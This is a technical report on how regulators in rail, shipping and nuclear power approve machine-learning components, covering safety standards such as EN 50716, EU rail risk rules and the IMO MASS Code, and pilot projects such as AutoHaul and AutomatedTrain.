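# Assurance of machine learning in autonomous trains, autonomous ships and nuclear plant control

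## What is being approved, and why learned components are hard to approve

Assurance is the work of showing, with evidence that outsiders can check, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Railways, shipping and nuclear power all rely on software for functions where an error can kill people, and in each sector an authority has to accept the evidence before the software enters service. The rules were developed for programs that engineers code by hand from written requirements. Developers now propose to use learned components, meaning software whose behaviour comes mainly from parameters fitted to data. The usual example is a neural network, which computes its outputs through a long chain of multiplications and additions. A training program adjusts the network's numerical weights until the outputs match a set of labelled examples.

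### One learned function in each sector

On the railway scale of automation, a train at grade of automation 3 (GoA3) has no driver but carries staff, and a train at GoA4 needs no staff on board. Driverless metros have run on conventional software since the 1980s, starting with lines in Kobe and Lille. Main lines are harder to automate, as Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at EPSF, the French railway safety authority, explain in *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*. A metro exchanges data with special equipment along its route, but developers want autonomous mainline trains to use existing track as it is, so the train itself has to read the signals and detect whatever lies ahead. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, say developers use machine learning for this kind of detection because it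 is difficult to write down as a procedure.

Boucault and colleagues describe a simplified obstacle detector in which a camera films the track and a network outputs one of six labels: no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train carries on if the label is no obstacle, makes an emergency stop for a human, animal, tree or rock, and speeds up to the maximum permitted for smoke. Labelling a rock as a tree makes no difference, since the train brakes either way, but if the network labels a person as smoke, the train speeds up towards them. Which errors matter therefore depends on what the rest of the train does with each output. For the same reason, European rail law authorises the whole vehicle and never the component alone.

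At sea, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) uses the term maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) for a ship that can operate to some degree without human interaction. In *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the IMO announced a code for such ships, which is voluntary for now. A collision-avoidance system uses radar echoes, camera images and the positions that other vessels broadcast to work out which vessels are on a collision course with the ship. It then selects a change of course or speed that keeps clear of them and obeys the traffic rules. A learned component may do only the recognition, such as telling a small wooden boat from wave clutter, or it may also select the manoeuvre. The flag administration, the government authority of the state where the ship is registered, certifies the ship. It often relies on a classification society, an organisation that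 writes technical rules for ships and surveys them.

In a nuclear plant, the software is part of the instrumentation and control system, which comprises the sensors, computers and actuators that monitor, regulate and protect the plant. A learned component could be a controller that adjusts the water flow to a steam generator, or a diagnostic aid that suggests to operators which fault caused a burst of alarms. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, sorts such uses by how much a failure would matter and how far the system acts without people. A diagnostic aid leaves operators time to check a suggestion before they act on it, but an AI-optimised protection algorithm may leave no time for a check. If it fails, something more robust has to catch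 the failure.

Advice can do harm too. The regulators give the example of a tool that studies turbine maintenance records and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, the reactor trips with it, and the protection systems have to act more often than planned. Boucault and colleagues also point out that when an advisory system misses a defect, the operator has no advice to question.

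The sectors also differ in their fallback states, which engineers define in advance and a system enters when it can no longer operate within its limits. A train can usually brake and stand still, but a ship that stops its engines keeps drifting among other traffic, and a reactor core keeps producing heat long after shutdown.

### How conventional safety software earns approval

The work starts from hazards, such as a train entering a curve too fast and derailing. The safety team decides how often the speed-protection function may fail dangerously and expresses this as a hazard rate, the expected number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. For functions that act only when needed, such as a reactor trip, the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails when it is needed. The team uses the target to assign a safety integrity level (SIL),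 a grade from 1 to 4 in which 4 is the strictest. Railway software below SIL 1 is graded as basic integrity. The standards require more rigour in all later work as the grade rises.

The next step is a written requirement, such as applying the emergency brake when measured speed exceeds permitted speed by more than 5 km/h. A designer assigns the requirement to a module, and a programmer writes the comparison. A tester then tries cases such as 4.9 and 5.1 km/h over the limit and a dead speed sensor. Each requirement is linked to particular lines of code and particular tests, and each line of code is linked back to a requirement. Engineers call this traceability. It lets a reviewer find requirements that have no code or tests, and code that no requirement calls for.

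The developer then sets out a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. An assessor independent of the developer judges it. The underlying logic, according to Boucault and colleagues, is that if people have written a complete set of rules, and the software codes and executes them correctly, the result will be the expected one.

### What breaks when behaviour lies in fitted parameters

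A neural network can be coded and executed perfectly and still fail because its weights are wrong. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) went through the aviation software standard DO-178C objective by objective and found three places where a neural network does not fit. Thomas and Conrad apply the same analysis to the railway software standard, EN 50716, which mentions artificial intelligence but gives no guidance on how to use it.

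**Traceability.** An obstacle detector may have millions of weights, and no engineer can trace the requirement "recognise a person" to particular ones. Older forms of machine learning were a little easier to trace. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that experts used to choose the features a model worked from, such as edges or texture, whereas a deep network forms its own. Dmitriev and colleagues considered treating the weights as configuration data, like a table of settings. DO-178C allows this, but the developer must then verify all the behaviour that results from the data. That is practical for a small table, but Dmitriev and colleagues judge it impossible for a large network.

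**Coverage.** Standards ask how thoroughly the tests exercise the requirements and also how much of the code they execute. The second measure is a useful alarm in ordinary software: if every requirement has a test and some lines still never run, then either a test is missing or the code does something nobody specified. A toy detector shows why the alarm stays silent for a network. Let it compute

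score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

from two image measurements x₁ and x₂, and report an obstacle when the score is above zero. With weights 2 and 1, b = −1 and the input (1, 0.5), the score is 1.5 and the detector reports an obstacle. Now change the first weight to −2. The same input gives −2.5 and the detector reports a clear track. Both runs execute the same arithmetic, and in both a single arbitrary input has covered everything except the other outcome of the final comparison. A second input covers that. The coverage figure is the same for the good detector and the dangerous one.

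A real network runs far more numbers through a few similar loops, so the effect is stronger. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment from Pei and colleagues' 2017 work on the testing tool DeepXplore, in which one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage. Measuring requirements coverage doesn't work either where the network itself is the only detailed statement of the requirements, because nobody can list them and match them to tests.

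**Verification.** Reviewers of conventional software read the detailed requirements and the design to judge whether they are accurate and consistent. Reviewers can't make that judgment by reading a file of weights. Running the model on test data can replace some of this review, and Dmitriev and colleagues accept it as partial evidence, as do Thomas and Conrad.

Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a neural network can still meet all the applicable aviation objectives at Level D, the lowest grade at which software has some effect on safety. They train the model before software development proper begins and treat the finished model as the detailed requirements. This works because the standard does not require developers to present detailed requirements or measure structural coverage at Level D. The result is therefore little evidence that networks could be approved for functions like obstacle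 detection or reactor protection, where the consequences of failure put the software in a stricter grade.

Thomas and Conrad propose a partial remedy for the railway. They split the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system or function is designed to work, into many small pieces, such as a person beside the track at dusk in light rain. Each piece gets its own requirement, share of the training data and tests, which reviewers can trace and check off. This doesn't solve the problem of code coverage, which has no generally accepted equivalent for neural networks. If the training data is also well controlled, they expect a component to reach roughly basic integrity, or possibly an initial safety integrity level. Most safety-critical uses need a higher level, so the rest of the system has to make up the difference.

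### A frozen model is deterministic, but nobody has fully specified it

People often explain these difficulties by calling neural networks random or unpredictable. For the models at issue here this is usually a mistake. A frozen model is a learned component whose parameters no longer change once it is approved. Give it the same image on the same hardware, with the arithmetic in the same order, and it returns the same answer every time. (Parallel processors can add numbers in a varying order and disturb the last digits, but engineers can fix the order.)

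A continually learning model adjusts its weights in service, so the model running on a train next month is not quite the one the assessor examined. Dmitriev and colleagues exclude such models from their analysis. Boucault and colleagues require that investigators be able to reproduce what a component did before an accident, which takes both the component in its state at the time and a recording of its inputs. They leave open whether developers must freeze learning before service and whether that would be enough, though it would not be enough without the recording.

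A frozen model lacks a complete specification. The rule about 5 km/h covers every speed that a train can reach, but no comparable rule defines which of all possible images show a person on the track. The training examples define the task implicitly, and Thomas and Conrad warn that such a definition can be ambiguous, biased or incomplete. If no example shows a person lying half under snow, no document or data set specifies the correct output for that image. The model will still produce an output, and it will produce the same one each time it receives that image.

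Boucault and colleagues trace wrong outputs to three causes, none of which involves chance at the moment of use. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the real boundary between categories, such as the one between a "proceed" signal and everything else. The training data may leave out situations that occur in service. Training may also stop at a solution that is not the best available.

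A frozen detector always gives the same answer to the same image, but its failures can be described by a probability because nobody can predict which obstacle will turn up next. If it misses 1 in 100 of the obstacles that occur within its ODD, its probability of failure on demand is 0.01. If a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, the rate of missed detections is 0.01 × 0.0001 per hour, or one in a million hours. Such figures have to come from sampling. Boucault and colleagues therefore expect the safety demonstration to be partly statistical, since a formal proof of accuracy seems out of reach to them. Developers can also add a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks the component during operation and reacts when an input or output looks unreliable.

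### AI in the product and AI in the toolbox

A developer can also use AI to write or check ordinary code, which raises a much more familiar problem. If a language model drafts the overspeed routine, the train still runs a few readable lines of code, and the model itself is not installed on it. Reviewers can trace those lines to the requirement, and testers can measure their coverage. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC ask whether the tool could introduce a fault or miss an existing one, and whether somebody can verify its output by other means. Nuclear standards such as IEC 60880 already set requirements for software tools, and the regulators suggest them as a starting point.

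If one model writes both the routine and its tests, the same misreading of the requirement can still end up in both, so the checks need some independence from the tool. Checks for the routine do exist, however. The program that trains a neural network is also a tool, but it produces a file of weights that no reviewer can read.

### Why sector rules decide more than general AI law

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight, but leaves most of the decisions described above to the sectors. Rail systems and marine equipment fall under laws listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. For high-risk AI in those products, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, applies little of the Act beyond its classification rule, a provision that lets member states permit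 real-world testing, and its final articles. The high-risk duties therefore do not bind a train builder directly. The European Commission's *Article 106* text instead requires the Commission to take them "into account" when it adopts further rail rules on AI safety components, and the European Commission's *Article 105* text does the same for marine equipment. Annex III, by contrast, lists safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply as high-risk, and the duties apply to them directly from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) confine this to systems that themselves protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and exclude tools that merely inform or optimise. The draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page show how fine this distinction can be.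 They class anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown procedures as high-risk, but not a system that warns the control centre of impending outages. None of the examples concerns a reactor. A learned function that trips a power reactor would seem to qualify as high-risk, and a diagnostic aid might or might not, but in both cases the plant would still need its nuclear regulator's acceptance.

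## Getting a learned function approved on a railway

European rail law does not ban learned components. They go through the same steps as any other change to the railway, most of which come from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). The company responsible for the change, typically a train operator, track manager or manufacturer, is called the "proposer". It judges how serious the change is, identifies the hazards, shows that each risk is acceptable and has an independent body check the work. For example, an operator might want to run its regional trains without a driver from the depot to the first platform, at no more than 40 km/h, using a neural network to detect people on the track.

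### From a proposed change to a list of hazards

The operator first considers whether the change affects safety. If it does, the operator judges whether the change is significant, because only a significant change needs the full process. If the change is not significant, a documented justification is enough.

The European Commission lists six criteria for this judgement. The first is the worst credible result of a failure. For the depot train this is a death, although barriers outside the system, such as a fence, count in the operator's favour. The second is how new the change is to the railway sector and to this operator. The operator also considers how complex the change is, whether it can monitor the change and intervene throughout its life, and whether it can reverse it. Finally, it takes into account recent safety-related changes to the same system that it judged not significant. Without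 this criterion, a developer who retrained a network every few months could present each version as a minor update.

Replacing the driver's vision with a network is hard to call an insignificant change. For a train that needs a new authorisation, whether the change is significant also matters less than it used to, because applicants are now expected to supply an independent safety assessment report in every case.

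Next the operator defines the system, including its purpose, boundary, interfaces and surroundings, and the assumptions that limit the analysis. A team with wide expertise then looks for all reasonably foreseeable hazards and enters them in a hazard record, with the measures against each one and the organisation responsible. One hazard for the depot train is that it keeps moving towards a person on the track. Possible causes include a wrong output from the network, a dirty lens and a brake command that never arrives. Experts can list many things that a driver might miss, but they find it harder to foresee what only a network would miss, such as a person whose coat resembles a pattern that the training images always showed on empty track.

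### Three ways to accept a risk

The operator can show that a risk is acceptable by following a code of practice, by comparing the system with a reference system, or by estimating the risk explicitly. The operator chooses which of these principles to use, and the assessment body may not impose one. A single project can use different principles for different hazards.

A code of practice is a written set of rules that controls a hazard when people apply it correctly. It must be widely recognised in the railway sector, or the operator must justify it and the assessment body must accept it. Once a suitable code covers a hazard, the risk counts as acceptable without further analysis. Such codes can cover much of the depot train, including its brakes and doors, but there is no generally recognised code for a network that detects people. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard,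 Lébé and colleagues (2026), all at the train manufacturer Alstom, point to DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a 2025 German specification for defining a railway ODD. The specification is useful, but describing the operating conditions carefully does not by itself prevent a network from missing a person.

A reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and surroundings must also be similar to those of the new system. A driverless metro, with its closed track and special trackside equipment, is a poor match for the depot train. The depot train with a driver is a much better match, but then the operator needs to know how well drivers detect people.

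The remaining option is explicit risk estimation, in which the operator estimates how often a hazard will cause harm and how severe the harm will be. The estimate can be in numbers, words or both, and the operator compares it with a criterion from European or national rules. The regulation sets numerical targets for electronic functions whose failure could directly kill people. The strictest is one failure in a billion operating hours.

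Besides meeting the numerical target, the operator must control systematic failures through processes set out in commonly acknowledged standards. The European Commission defines a systematic failure as one that happens repeatedly under particular inputs or conditions. A frozen model that misses the same person in the same image every time fits this definition well. An operator who turns to explicit estimation because there is no code of practice therefore still needs the software standards.

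The target can be less demanding if a barrier outside the system would prevent the accident or reduce its severity. The operator must then show that the barrier and the weaker function together achieve the same level of safety.

### What the three standards govern

These standards come from CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization. EN 50126 covers the whole railway system over its life. Engineers use it to assess risks, set safety requirements and divide them among subsystems, and software gets its safety integrity level through this process. EN 50129 covers safety-related electronic systems for signalling and specifies what their safety case must contain. EN 50716 (CENELEC, *Railway Applications*, 2023) governs how developers write, test and maintain software for signalling and trains. It replaced two older standards, and CENELEC's members had until 30 October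 2026 to withdraw national standards that conflict with it.

Developers take the safety integrity level (SIL) from the EN 50126 analysis and look up the techniques for that level in EN 50716, which gives no help in choosing one. SIL 1 and SIL 2 require the same techniques, as do SIL 3 and SIL 4. CENELEC concedes in the introduction to EN 50716 that nobody knows how to prove reasonably complex safety software free of faults. The standard relies on disciplined development and checking instead, so it would be unfair to reject a learned component merely because its developer can't prove it free of faults. However, much of the prescribed checking depends on requirements and code that people can read.

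### "Not recommended" is not a ban

Machine learning appears in the standard's list of techniques for software architecture, Table A.3. At basic integrity the entry is a dash, which means no recommendation for or against. From SIL 1 to SIL 4 it is "NR", for not recommended. Some other entries, the last two from elsewhere in the standard, help to put this in context:

| Technique or measure | Basic integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
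|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Graceful degradation | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Traceability | Recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Testing every branch of the code | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |

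A developer may use a technique marked NR, but has to record the reasons in the software quality assurance plan or a document it refers to. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has a similar duty to explain why.

Machine learning shares its NR rating with dynamic reconfiguration, in which running software rearranges itself to carry on after part of the hardware fails, and with two methods of recovering from faults. One plausible reason is that all of these techniques make it hard to examine in advance everything the software might do. A developer who wants to switch between several neural networks in service may have to justify both the machine learning and the reconfiguration. Graceful degradation, which drops less important functions to keep the essential ones running, has a much better rating.

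The NR rating weakens the developer's position with the software assessor. CENELEC publishes approved combinations of techniques for each level. If a developer uses one of these, the assessor must accept the choice and checks only that the developer applied the techniques correctly. If the developer uses a different combination, the assessor may accept or reject the justification for it. A developer could therefore spend years on a SIL 2 network, write a careful rationale for it and still fail to persuade the assessor.

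The requirements for basic integrity are lighter. For example, the standard only recommends traceability and makes no recommendation for a software assessment report. This fits Thomas and Conrad's estimate that a learned component with well-controlled data could reach roughly that grade.

### Four problems that CENELEC considers unsolved

The rationale for using an NR technique would have to deal with the problems in clause C.3 of EN 50716, which gives guidance on machine learning. The clause first covers the conventional parts. People write the program that defines the network's structure and the program that trains it, and they have to follow the usual rules for both if the application needs a SIL. The software that runs the trained network on board is likely to follow those rules too. The problems are in the trained result, and in 2023 CENELEC was not confident that any technique in existence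 or in development could solve them.

**The training data must be complete and accurate.** It must contain enough cases that the train is sufficiently unlikely to meet a situation they don't represent. The clause gives no figure for "sufficiently". In *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), Josh H, John McD and colleagues report a small check that shows how a data set can fall short. They work from a rule that a British driver should be able to see a signal for 4 to 8 seconds before passing it. At 125 mph, or about 55 metres per second, this means seeing it from 220 to 440 metres away. They trained a standard image detector on OSDaR23, a public railway data set, and tested it on pictures of green signals taken from 400 metres. It produced no valid detections. This did not surprise them, because the data set concentrates on obstacles and track, often at low resolution.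 A developer who had checked only that the data set contained railway scenes would not have expected the failure.

Testers lack a useful measure of coverage for a trained network, and they cannot compensate with static analysis as they can for ordinary software. Static analysis examines code without running it, for instance to find instructions that the program can never reach. CENELEC sees no equivalent for a trained network, because nobody can read its structure as they can read code.

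Without a complete specification, it is hard to check that a network has learned the right function. Suppose every track worker in the training and test images wears an orange jacket. A network that has learned to find orange jackets will pass all the tests, although the developer wanted it to find people.

**Adversarial attacks and missing causality.** A small change to an image, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can completely change the label a network gives it. CENELEC attributes this partly to networks learning statistical correlations between inputs and outputs without modelling cause and effect.

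Researchers have made some progress on this last problem. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe methods that attach a certificate to an individual prediction. The certificate is a number c that guarantees

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ smaller than c,

where x is the image and f(x) is the network's output. One way to obtain it is to limit how fast the network's score can change as the image changes, a limit known as the Lipschitz constant.

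The toy detector's score is 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, so its Lipschitz constant, the most the score can change per unit of change in the input, is √5, or about 2.24. For the input (1, 0.5) the score is 1.5, and the detector reports an obstacle. The certificate is 1.5 / 2.24 = 0.67, which means that no smaller change to the input can alter that answer. The dangerous version, in which the first weight is −2, has the same Lipschitz constant but gives this input a score of −2.5 and reports a clear track. Its certificate is 2.5 / 2.24 = 1.12, so the wrong answer has a stronger guarantee than the right one. Certificates help against small disturbances, and Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest using a low certificate to trigger a fallback or call in a person. But certificates offer no protection if the network has learned the wrong function, which is CENELEC's third problem.

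Better explanations of what a network does might help with that, but the Alstom team is cautious about these too. Common explanation methods only approximate how the model reaches its output and can mislead, for example when several inputs tend to vary together. For now, the team considers explanations safe only when they come from models simple enough to read, such as decision trees. Camera-based obstacle detection usually relies on far more complex models.

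### The 2026 draft amendment

In April 2026, CENELEC sent its members a draft amendment to its guidance, *Railway Applications* (2026), for comment by 26 June. The amendment would add notes on AI-based tools, including generative AI, and reorganise and expand clause C.3. It contains no new technical requirement.

The original proposal, the British Standards Institution's *NWIP EN 50716:2023/prA1 Railway Applications*, explains this restraint. Standards for verifying machine learning in safety-critical work are still at an early stage, so the committee had little mature material to build on. It also wanted to clear up a misunderstanding about the list of architecture techniques. The list is mainly for software that performs safety functions, so its NR rating does not strictly apply to AI in a support tool.

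The amendment would make the position of such tools clearer for developers who already use them. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026) describes a German research project in which the software company Codewerk is developing AI that drafts test cases for engineers to adapt. The aim is to cut testing effort by more than half. The amendment would do little for the depot train's network, since the committee intended to leave the standard's basic recommendations unchanged.

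As of December 2026 the amendment still appears to be a draft. If members approve it, they would have up to three years to withdraw conflicting national standards under the proposed timetable.

### Independent assessment and authorisation

Once the operator has evidence that the system meets its safety requirements, an assessment body examines it. This body's role differs from that of the software assessor under EN 50716. The operator usually appoints the body and should do so as early as possible. The body may be an outside company, a suitably independent part of the operator's organisation, or the national safety authority if that authority offers the service. It studies the change, checks the operator's processes for managing safety and quality, and checks whether people followed them. It needs competence in every part of the railway that the change affects, which for the depot train would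 presumably include machine learning.

The operator decides whether and how to act on the conclusions of the assessment body's report, but must justify any disagreement in writing. The operator then declares that it has controlled all identified hazards and their risks to an acceptable level. When a significant change forms part of a vehicle authorisation, the national safety authority must accept this declaration and may request more checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. This keeps authorities from repeating the assessment body's work, but it also means that approval of a learned component depends heavily on how well one assessment body understands the technology.

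Boucault and colleagues, at the French authority, start from the principle that a change must not lower the railway's overall safety. They expect a subsystem that contains machine learning to be auditable, and to be certifiable so that it can count in the safety demonstration for the whole train. They think some of the remaining challenges are within reach and others may need further research. Their open questions include how many tests would be statistically significant and whether the component's certificate should be reviewed periodically. An applicant could therefore follow every step of the European process without knowing in advance how much evidence would be enough.

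Jovicic (2022), of the European Union Agency for Railways, explains that the independent check is also meant to let countries rely on one another's work. Once an assessment body has accepted a system, another body is not allowed to reassess it if the new use has the same functional, operational and environmental conditions and equivalent criteria for accepting risk. A conventional overspeed routine can meet these conditions on many railways, but an obstacle detector trained on images of dry Spanish summers would probably need a new assessment before being used in a Finnish winter.

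### Australia accredits the operator in stages

Britain kept the European method after leaving the EU, and the Office of Rail and Road publishes guidance on it. Australia uses a different method and has approved driverless trains on open track. The mining company Rio Tinto runs them with a system called AutoHaul on its iron ore railway in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. The railway has about 1,700 km of track and 200 locomotives.

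Doggett (2023) describes how the Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) approved Rio Tinto's driverless train system in stages. The regulator first approved a single movement in a yard, then a series of journeys in controlled conditions. The accreditation strategy progressed from passive operation to driver assistance, then attended running, then driverless running, and ended in full approval with conditions. When assessing the move to driverless running, the regulator concentrated on the safety argument and on whether Rio Tinto had the competence and capacity to manage the risks and carry out its safety management plans. The company also took officials on test runs early in development, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*.

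By the time of the approval, more than 65 per cent of the kilometres on the network were already autonomous, with drivers on board to intervene, as iTnews' *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulatory approval* reports. This staged approach would suit a learned component well, because its developer could collect evidence in real conditions while a driver was there to catch mistakes. European projects can run supervised trials too, but Regulation 402/2013 does not set out similar steps towards driverless running. However, an approval under the Australian approach is harder to transfer to another railway, because it rests on one company's competence.

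AutoHaul did not test how the Australian regime handles machine learning, however. Its trains run under the European Train Control System (ETCS), a conventional signalling system that supervises train movements. According to Hughes (2022), a loaded train weighs about 37,000 tonnes and needs more than 700 metres to stop, so it would often be unable to stop in time for a car spotted from the locomotive. The railway instead protects its public level crossings with equipment on the ground. Hitachi Review describes a laser system that detects objects within the crossing, with cameras for surveillance.

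### Driverless trains on open track

AutoHaul is the clearest example of driverless trains in regular service on open track. It has run at GoA4 since 2018 and had covered more than 30 million kilometres by 2022, according to Hughes. The trade article *AutoHaul* reports a three-month pilot on the railway of a learned obstacle detection system from Rail Vision, and presents it as having dealt with important safety concerns. A three-month pilot is weak support for that claim, and it is not a regulator's approval to rely on the system.

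No learned component appears to perform an approved safety function on any driverless train now running on open track. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues wrote in 2026 that railways apply AI only to functions that are not safety-critical. They work for one manufacturer, so their claim may not hold for every railway, but the European projects are consistent with it.

Trains on Hamburg's automated suburban railway, the S-Bahn, keep a driver on board whenever they carry passengers. They turn around without staff at the end of the line, as Future Transport-News' *World Premiere* reports. In the Netherlands, a passenger train drove itself a few kilometres from a yard to Groningen station in 2023. These were test runs without passengers, Claij (2026) notes in *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein*.

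The German AutomatedTrain project, which ended in September 2026, came closest to the depot example. A Siemens Mireo train prepared itself for service and drove from a siding to a platform with no driver, at up to 40 km/h. It used sensors to detect objects on the track, compared the sensor data with a digital map, and could sound the horn or brake. Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* presents this as proof that fully automated driving is feasible on open railways. The tests took place at Siemens' own test centre, so they show that the functions work together at low speed, but with far less exposure to trespassers, bad weather and unusual objects than on a public line.

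Siemens' safety platform, AVVO, monitors the train's movement and brings it to a safe state after a malfunction. It may not respond when a person goes undetected, because the camera, computer and network could all be working as designed.

A second AutomatedTrain vehicle did run on a public network, the Stuttgart S-Bahn. Bosch used it to test obstacle detection in shadow mode, where the system recorded what it detected but had no control over the train. Digitale Schiene Deutschland also reports that TÜV Süd, an independent safety assessor, assessed the architecture and requirements, which the project developed under the first five phases of EN 50126. Those phases come before design and implementation, so TÜV Süd was not approving a finished detector.

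Denmark's state railway has ordered 226 GoA4 trains for the Copenhagen suburban network, with deliveries from 2032 and full driverless operation planned for 2033, according to *Siemens, Stadler Confirm €3B Copenhagen S-Bane GoA4 Train Deal* (2026). In Germany, Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn are drawing on AutomatedTrain and an earlier research project, safe.trAIn, to equip an ICE 4 high-speed train for depot work. A person will drive it remotely from a control station on the site.

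## Getting a learned function approved on a ship

On a ship, the flag administration decides whether to accept a learned function, and a classification society often does much of the technical work. Since 1 July 2026, both have had an international text to work from, the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). The Code is voluntary, so its provisions mostly use "should" rather than "shall". It does not mention artificial intelligence or machine learning.

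One example is a small container ship that sails between two neighbouring countries with a reduced crew. A neural network detects other vessels, including small wooden boats, in camera images. A conventional program combines the network's output with radar data and steers the ship clear of those vessels, while an officer supervises from a control centre ashore.

### Which ships the Code covers and who signs

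The Code applies to cargo ships that come under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. It does not cover passenger ships, warships or high-speed cargo craft. The committee invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to ships of less than 500 gross tonnage. Even for a large cargo ship, the Code applies only if the flag administration judges that the existing rules are impracticable or insufficient. Two administrations could therefore disagree about whether the same ship needs it.

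The Code covers a ship only if its automation augments or replaces work that the crew on board would otherwise do. The container ship's network does part of a lookout's job, so the ship qualifies even though people are still on the bridge. Shipping Australia (2026) points out that the Code applies to individual functions and does not assign a degree of autonomy to the whole ship. This suits learned components, which usually take over one task at a time.

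The administration, or an organisation it recognises (typically a classification society), issues a MASS Safety Certificate after a survey of the ship. The control centre ashore needs its own certificate for each ship it operates.

The certificate lapses if the ship moves to another country's flag, and the new administration must satisfy itself that the ship qualifies before issuing another. European railways generally may not reassess a system that an assessment body has already accepted for equivalent conditions, but a shipowner with an approved detector has no such protection. Coastal states also have a say, and when the committee discussed the draft, one repeated that it has the right to regulate whether autonomous ships enter its waters.

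### Five steps from concept to operation

The Code calls the party seeking approval, often the shipowner or operator, the "submitter". The approval process builds on older IMO guidelines, MSC.1/Circ.1455, for designs that depart from the normal rules but are claimed to be equally safe. The process has five steps, which may overlap, and the administration can accept a different process.

During preliminary design development, the submitter writes a concept of operations, which the administration uses to assess every later step. The concept describes the ship, its autonomous and remote functions, the people involved and the limits of operation. For the container ship, it might limit autonomous navigation to daylight and to times when no more than a stated number of ships are within six nautical miles. The submitter also does a first, high-level risk assessment to identify the functions that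 matter most for safety, and drafts an "approval basis" that lists the requirements the ship has to meet.

**Preliminary design approval.** The submitter now assesses the risks of every function that autonomous or remote operation affects. A task allocation summary shows what people and machines each do in normal conditions and in emergencies, so that the administration can judge whether the operators' workload is realistic. A regulatory gap analysis lists the rules the design departs from and explains why the alternative is equivalent. The submitter also writes a verification and validation plan, which must cover incorrect and unexpected inputs. For the network, these might include low sun, salt on the lens and a type of boat missing from the training images.

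**Testing and simulation.** The submitter carries out the plan and reports the results. The Code recommends simulation or model tests before full-scale trials, but simulation may not replace those trials.

For final approval, the submitter summarises the case for equivalence, declares that the ship meets the approval basis, and proposes operating restrictions and future survey requirements. The ship receives its certificate after an initial survey.

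**Operation.** If the approved concept or its assumptions change, the submitter repeats the affected part of the risk assessment and updates the documents.

The administration approves the test plan before the main tests, so it can hold the submitter of a learned component to a pass mark chosen in advance. The Code weakens this protection by allowing the plan and the approval basis to change in response to test results. Such changes can be legitimate, for example if the tests reveal a hazard nobody had considered. But if the network misses too many boats at dusk, the administration needs to notice whether the submitter has improved the network, restricted the ship to daylight or simply lowered the pass mark.

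### What the risk assessment has to show

The benchmark throughout is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, but the Code sets no numerical target. It defines an intolerable risk only as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable, so the submitter and the administration have to agree on the evaluation criteria themselves, including how many boats a network may miss. For that they need to know how often a human lookout misses a small boat, just as the operator of the driverless depot train needed to know how well drivers detect people.

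The submitter also chooses the method of analysis, which must be appropriate to the approval step. The Code refers to several, including IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic systems, and a tool that the European Maritime Safety Agency provides for autonomous ships. Another is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is used to find unsafe commands that can occur even when no part of the system has broken, so it suits a network that can miss a boat ahead.

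The Code defines a failure as the loss of an item's ability to perform its specified function. This doesn't cover a network that never learned to recognise a wooden canoe, because the network had no such ability to lose. However, the risk assessment must also cover "systemic" hazards, and the Code's definition of a systemic failure includes flaws and oversights inherent in a system's structure. A submitter who lists only broken equipment and crashed software would therefore leave out hazards the Code expects to be covered, including the most characteristic way for a network to go wrong.

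The assessment must consider single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. Heavy rain, for instance, blurs the camera image and clutters the radar picture, so the two sensors back each other up less well than on a clear day. The Code calls for independent layers of protection, including predefined fallback states, with the number of layers proportional to the risk.

### Operating while still under test

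A developer needs experience at sea to show that a detector works, but a ship normally needs its certificates before it can trade. The Code therefore provides for provisional certificates, which allow a ship and its control centre to start operating during the third step.

The administration can issue provisional certificates before the full-scale test of the ship, but only after the submitter has tested and verified the individual systems, had any simulation results accepted, and updated the design documents to match. The network therefore has to pass its own tests first, and the provisional period shows how it performs as part of the ship. The certificate limits the tests to a stated period and area. The ship should also have extra protection, such as a different mode of operation from the final design. For example, the container ship could sail with a full bridge watch while the system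 proposes manoeuvres and an officer carries them out.

This resembles the staged approval of driverless trains in Australia, where Rio Tinto collected evidence with drivers still on board. Unlike the Australian regulator's strategy, the Code does not define intermediate stages of increasing autonomy. It also sets no minimum number of hours at sea or encounters with other vessels. A ship might meet the terms of a provisional certificate after a month in quiet coastal waters, having encountered very few unlit wooden boats.

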